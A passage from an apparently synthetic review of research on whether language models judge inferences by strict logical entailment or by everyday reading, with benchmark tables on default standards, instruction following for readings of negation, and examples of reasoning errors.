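| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.62 | 0.99 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (reasoning) | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think (reasoning) | 0.36 | 0.86 | −0.50 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct | −0.12 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | −0.27 | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.41 | −0.13 | −0.51 |

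When they were not told which standard to use, all the reasoning models leaned towards formal logic and the others towards everyday judgement. The two Qwen3 models share one base model and the two OLMo models share another, so the difference within each pair probably comes from later training. That training often uses mathematics, where formal answers are rewarded.

The models' tendency to give the everyday answer is weaker than the averages suggest. It comes mostly from the items about cake or fruit and about rain or snow. On the other four patterns, the models without reasoning training gave the everyday answer only about 43% of the time.

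A model can also give the everyday answer for the wrong reason. Qwen3 Instruct was right, by everyday standards, to reject the step from "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle" to "you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home". But its explanation was partly that burning plastic is bad for health and the environment. That is a judgement about plausibility, and it might not have stopped the model from accepting "you ought to recycle it or reuse it", which has the same fault. Testing models on pairs of items that differ only in whether the added alternative is harmful would show how much of their tendency to give everyday answers comes from understanding the sentence.

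The everyday labels come from the literature on these patterns, and the researchers leave asking ordinary people about the 200 items for later work. The basic question was also whether one statement "follows from" another. A logician would take that as a request for the formal answer, so a model that gives the formal answer has not necessarily misunderstood anything.

### Can a model use the standard it is given?

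A model that reads as people do in everyday life may fail a strict test because it has answered a different question, but it should still be able to judge only what follows when told to. Most of the models could do this on the items of Ozeki and colleagues. The formal instruction brought six of the seven to 0.84 or higher, and only Llama 3.3 70B still leaned towards everyday judgement. Moving models towards everyday judgement was harder. Even when told to consider what people would naturally infer, the two gpt-oss models split about evenly between the two standards. Telling models to decide for themselves which kind of reasoning suited each item had no consistent effect.

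Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, ran a similar test on the word "not". Suppose that Ann will come to a party if Ben is not coming, and Ben will come if Ann is not coming. If nobody comes without a reason, there are two possible outcomes: Ann comes alone, or Ben does. Whether Ann will come depends on which established reading of "not" is in force:

- **Credulous:** yes, because she comes in at least one outcome.
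- **Sceptical:** no, because she does not come in every outcome.
- **Well-founded:** undefined, because the rules do not settle it.
- **Negation as failure:** "not" means that the attempt to prove something has failed. Here the attempt goes round in circles and never ends.

The researchers generated 120 sets of rules, used solvers to find the right answer under each reading, and put the rules into English. The table gives accuracy when the prompt named the reading.

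| Model | Credulous | Sceptical | Well-founded | Negation as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |

The three weakest models also changed their answers more than half the time when the same rules came in a different order, which makes no logical difference. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did. DeepSeek-R1's score for the well-founded reading understates how well it reasoned. When the right answer was "undefined", it reached that conclusion in its written reasoning 80% of the time but chose the matching option only 26% of the time.

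When no reading was named, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as each other on all 120 items. They answered yes or no only if at least one outcome was consistent and all consistent outcomes agreed. Otherwise, they said they could not tell. This rule matches none of the four readings, but it is close to the definition of entailment, which also requires a conclusion to hold in every situation that fits the premises.

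The best models can therefore adopt a stated standard, at least for artificial rules of one fixed size. Neither study tests whether they can set aside background knowledge, because such knowledge has little bearing on the made-up rules in one, and the conflicts in the other depend mainly on words such as "or" and "might". When background knowledge favours an answer, instructions have worked less well. GPT-3.5 still accepted familiar conclusions after researchers told it to ignore whether they were true, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often accepted neutral conclusions about contracts despite full guidelines. An everyday default cannot excuse these answers, because the instructions specified which standard to use.

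### Which errors remain errors?

The table applies both standards to conclusions that models or people have drawn. A reasonable reader here means someone who trusts the writer and accepts only what the text gives good reason to believe.

| Premises and conclusion | Strictly entailed? | Would a reasonable reader accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some students passed. So not all did. | No | Yes, if the speaker knows all the results |
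| Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right. So Bush was right. | No | Yes |
| Pip is a bird. So Pip flies. | No | Yes, until an exception comes to light |
| George Bush resided in Texas. So George Bush is a politician from Texas. | No | No |
| Some bears have the T9 hormone. So my bear has it. | No | No |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | No | No |

Accepting any of the last three conclusions is a mistake by both standards. A reader may already believe that Bush is a politician or that dogs are canines, but the premises give no good reason to think so. Attestation bias is therefore a real error, and so are accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions and extending a property from some members of a category to any member. Accepting the first three conclusions is an error only if the task is to judge strict entailment.

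Whether it is a mistake to reject a valid argument because its conclusion is absurd also depends on the standard. A reader would not believe the premise that all spider monkeys are elephants, and so would not infer from it that the conclusion is most likely true. Rejecting the argument is a mistake only when the task is to assume the premises, as in tests of syllogisms and in much legal and scientific work.

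Summaries of research are harder to classify. If 60 of the 100 adults in a trial had less pain after taking a drug, many readers would infer that the drug relieves pain. A careful reader would first ask how many people improved without it. The broader claim might therefore match what readers typically infer but not what they are justified in inferring.

Which standard to apply should depend on what the answer is for. Gemini 3 Pro may have guessed well about the patient with pancreatitis, but a doctor deciding whether to order the missing tests needs to know that the answer was a guess. The model could have replied that severe disease seemed unlikely but that the score could not yet rule it out.
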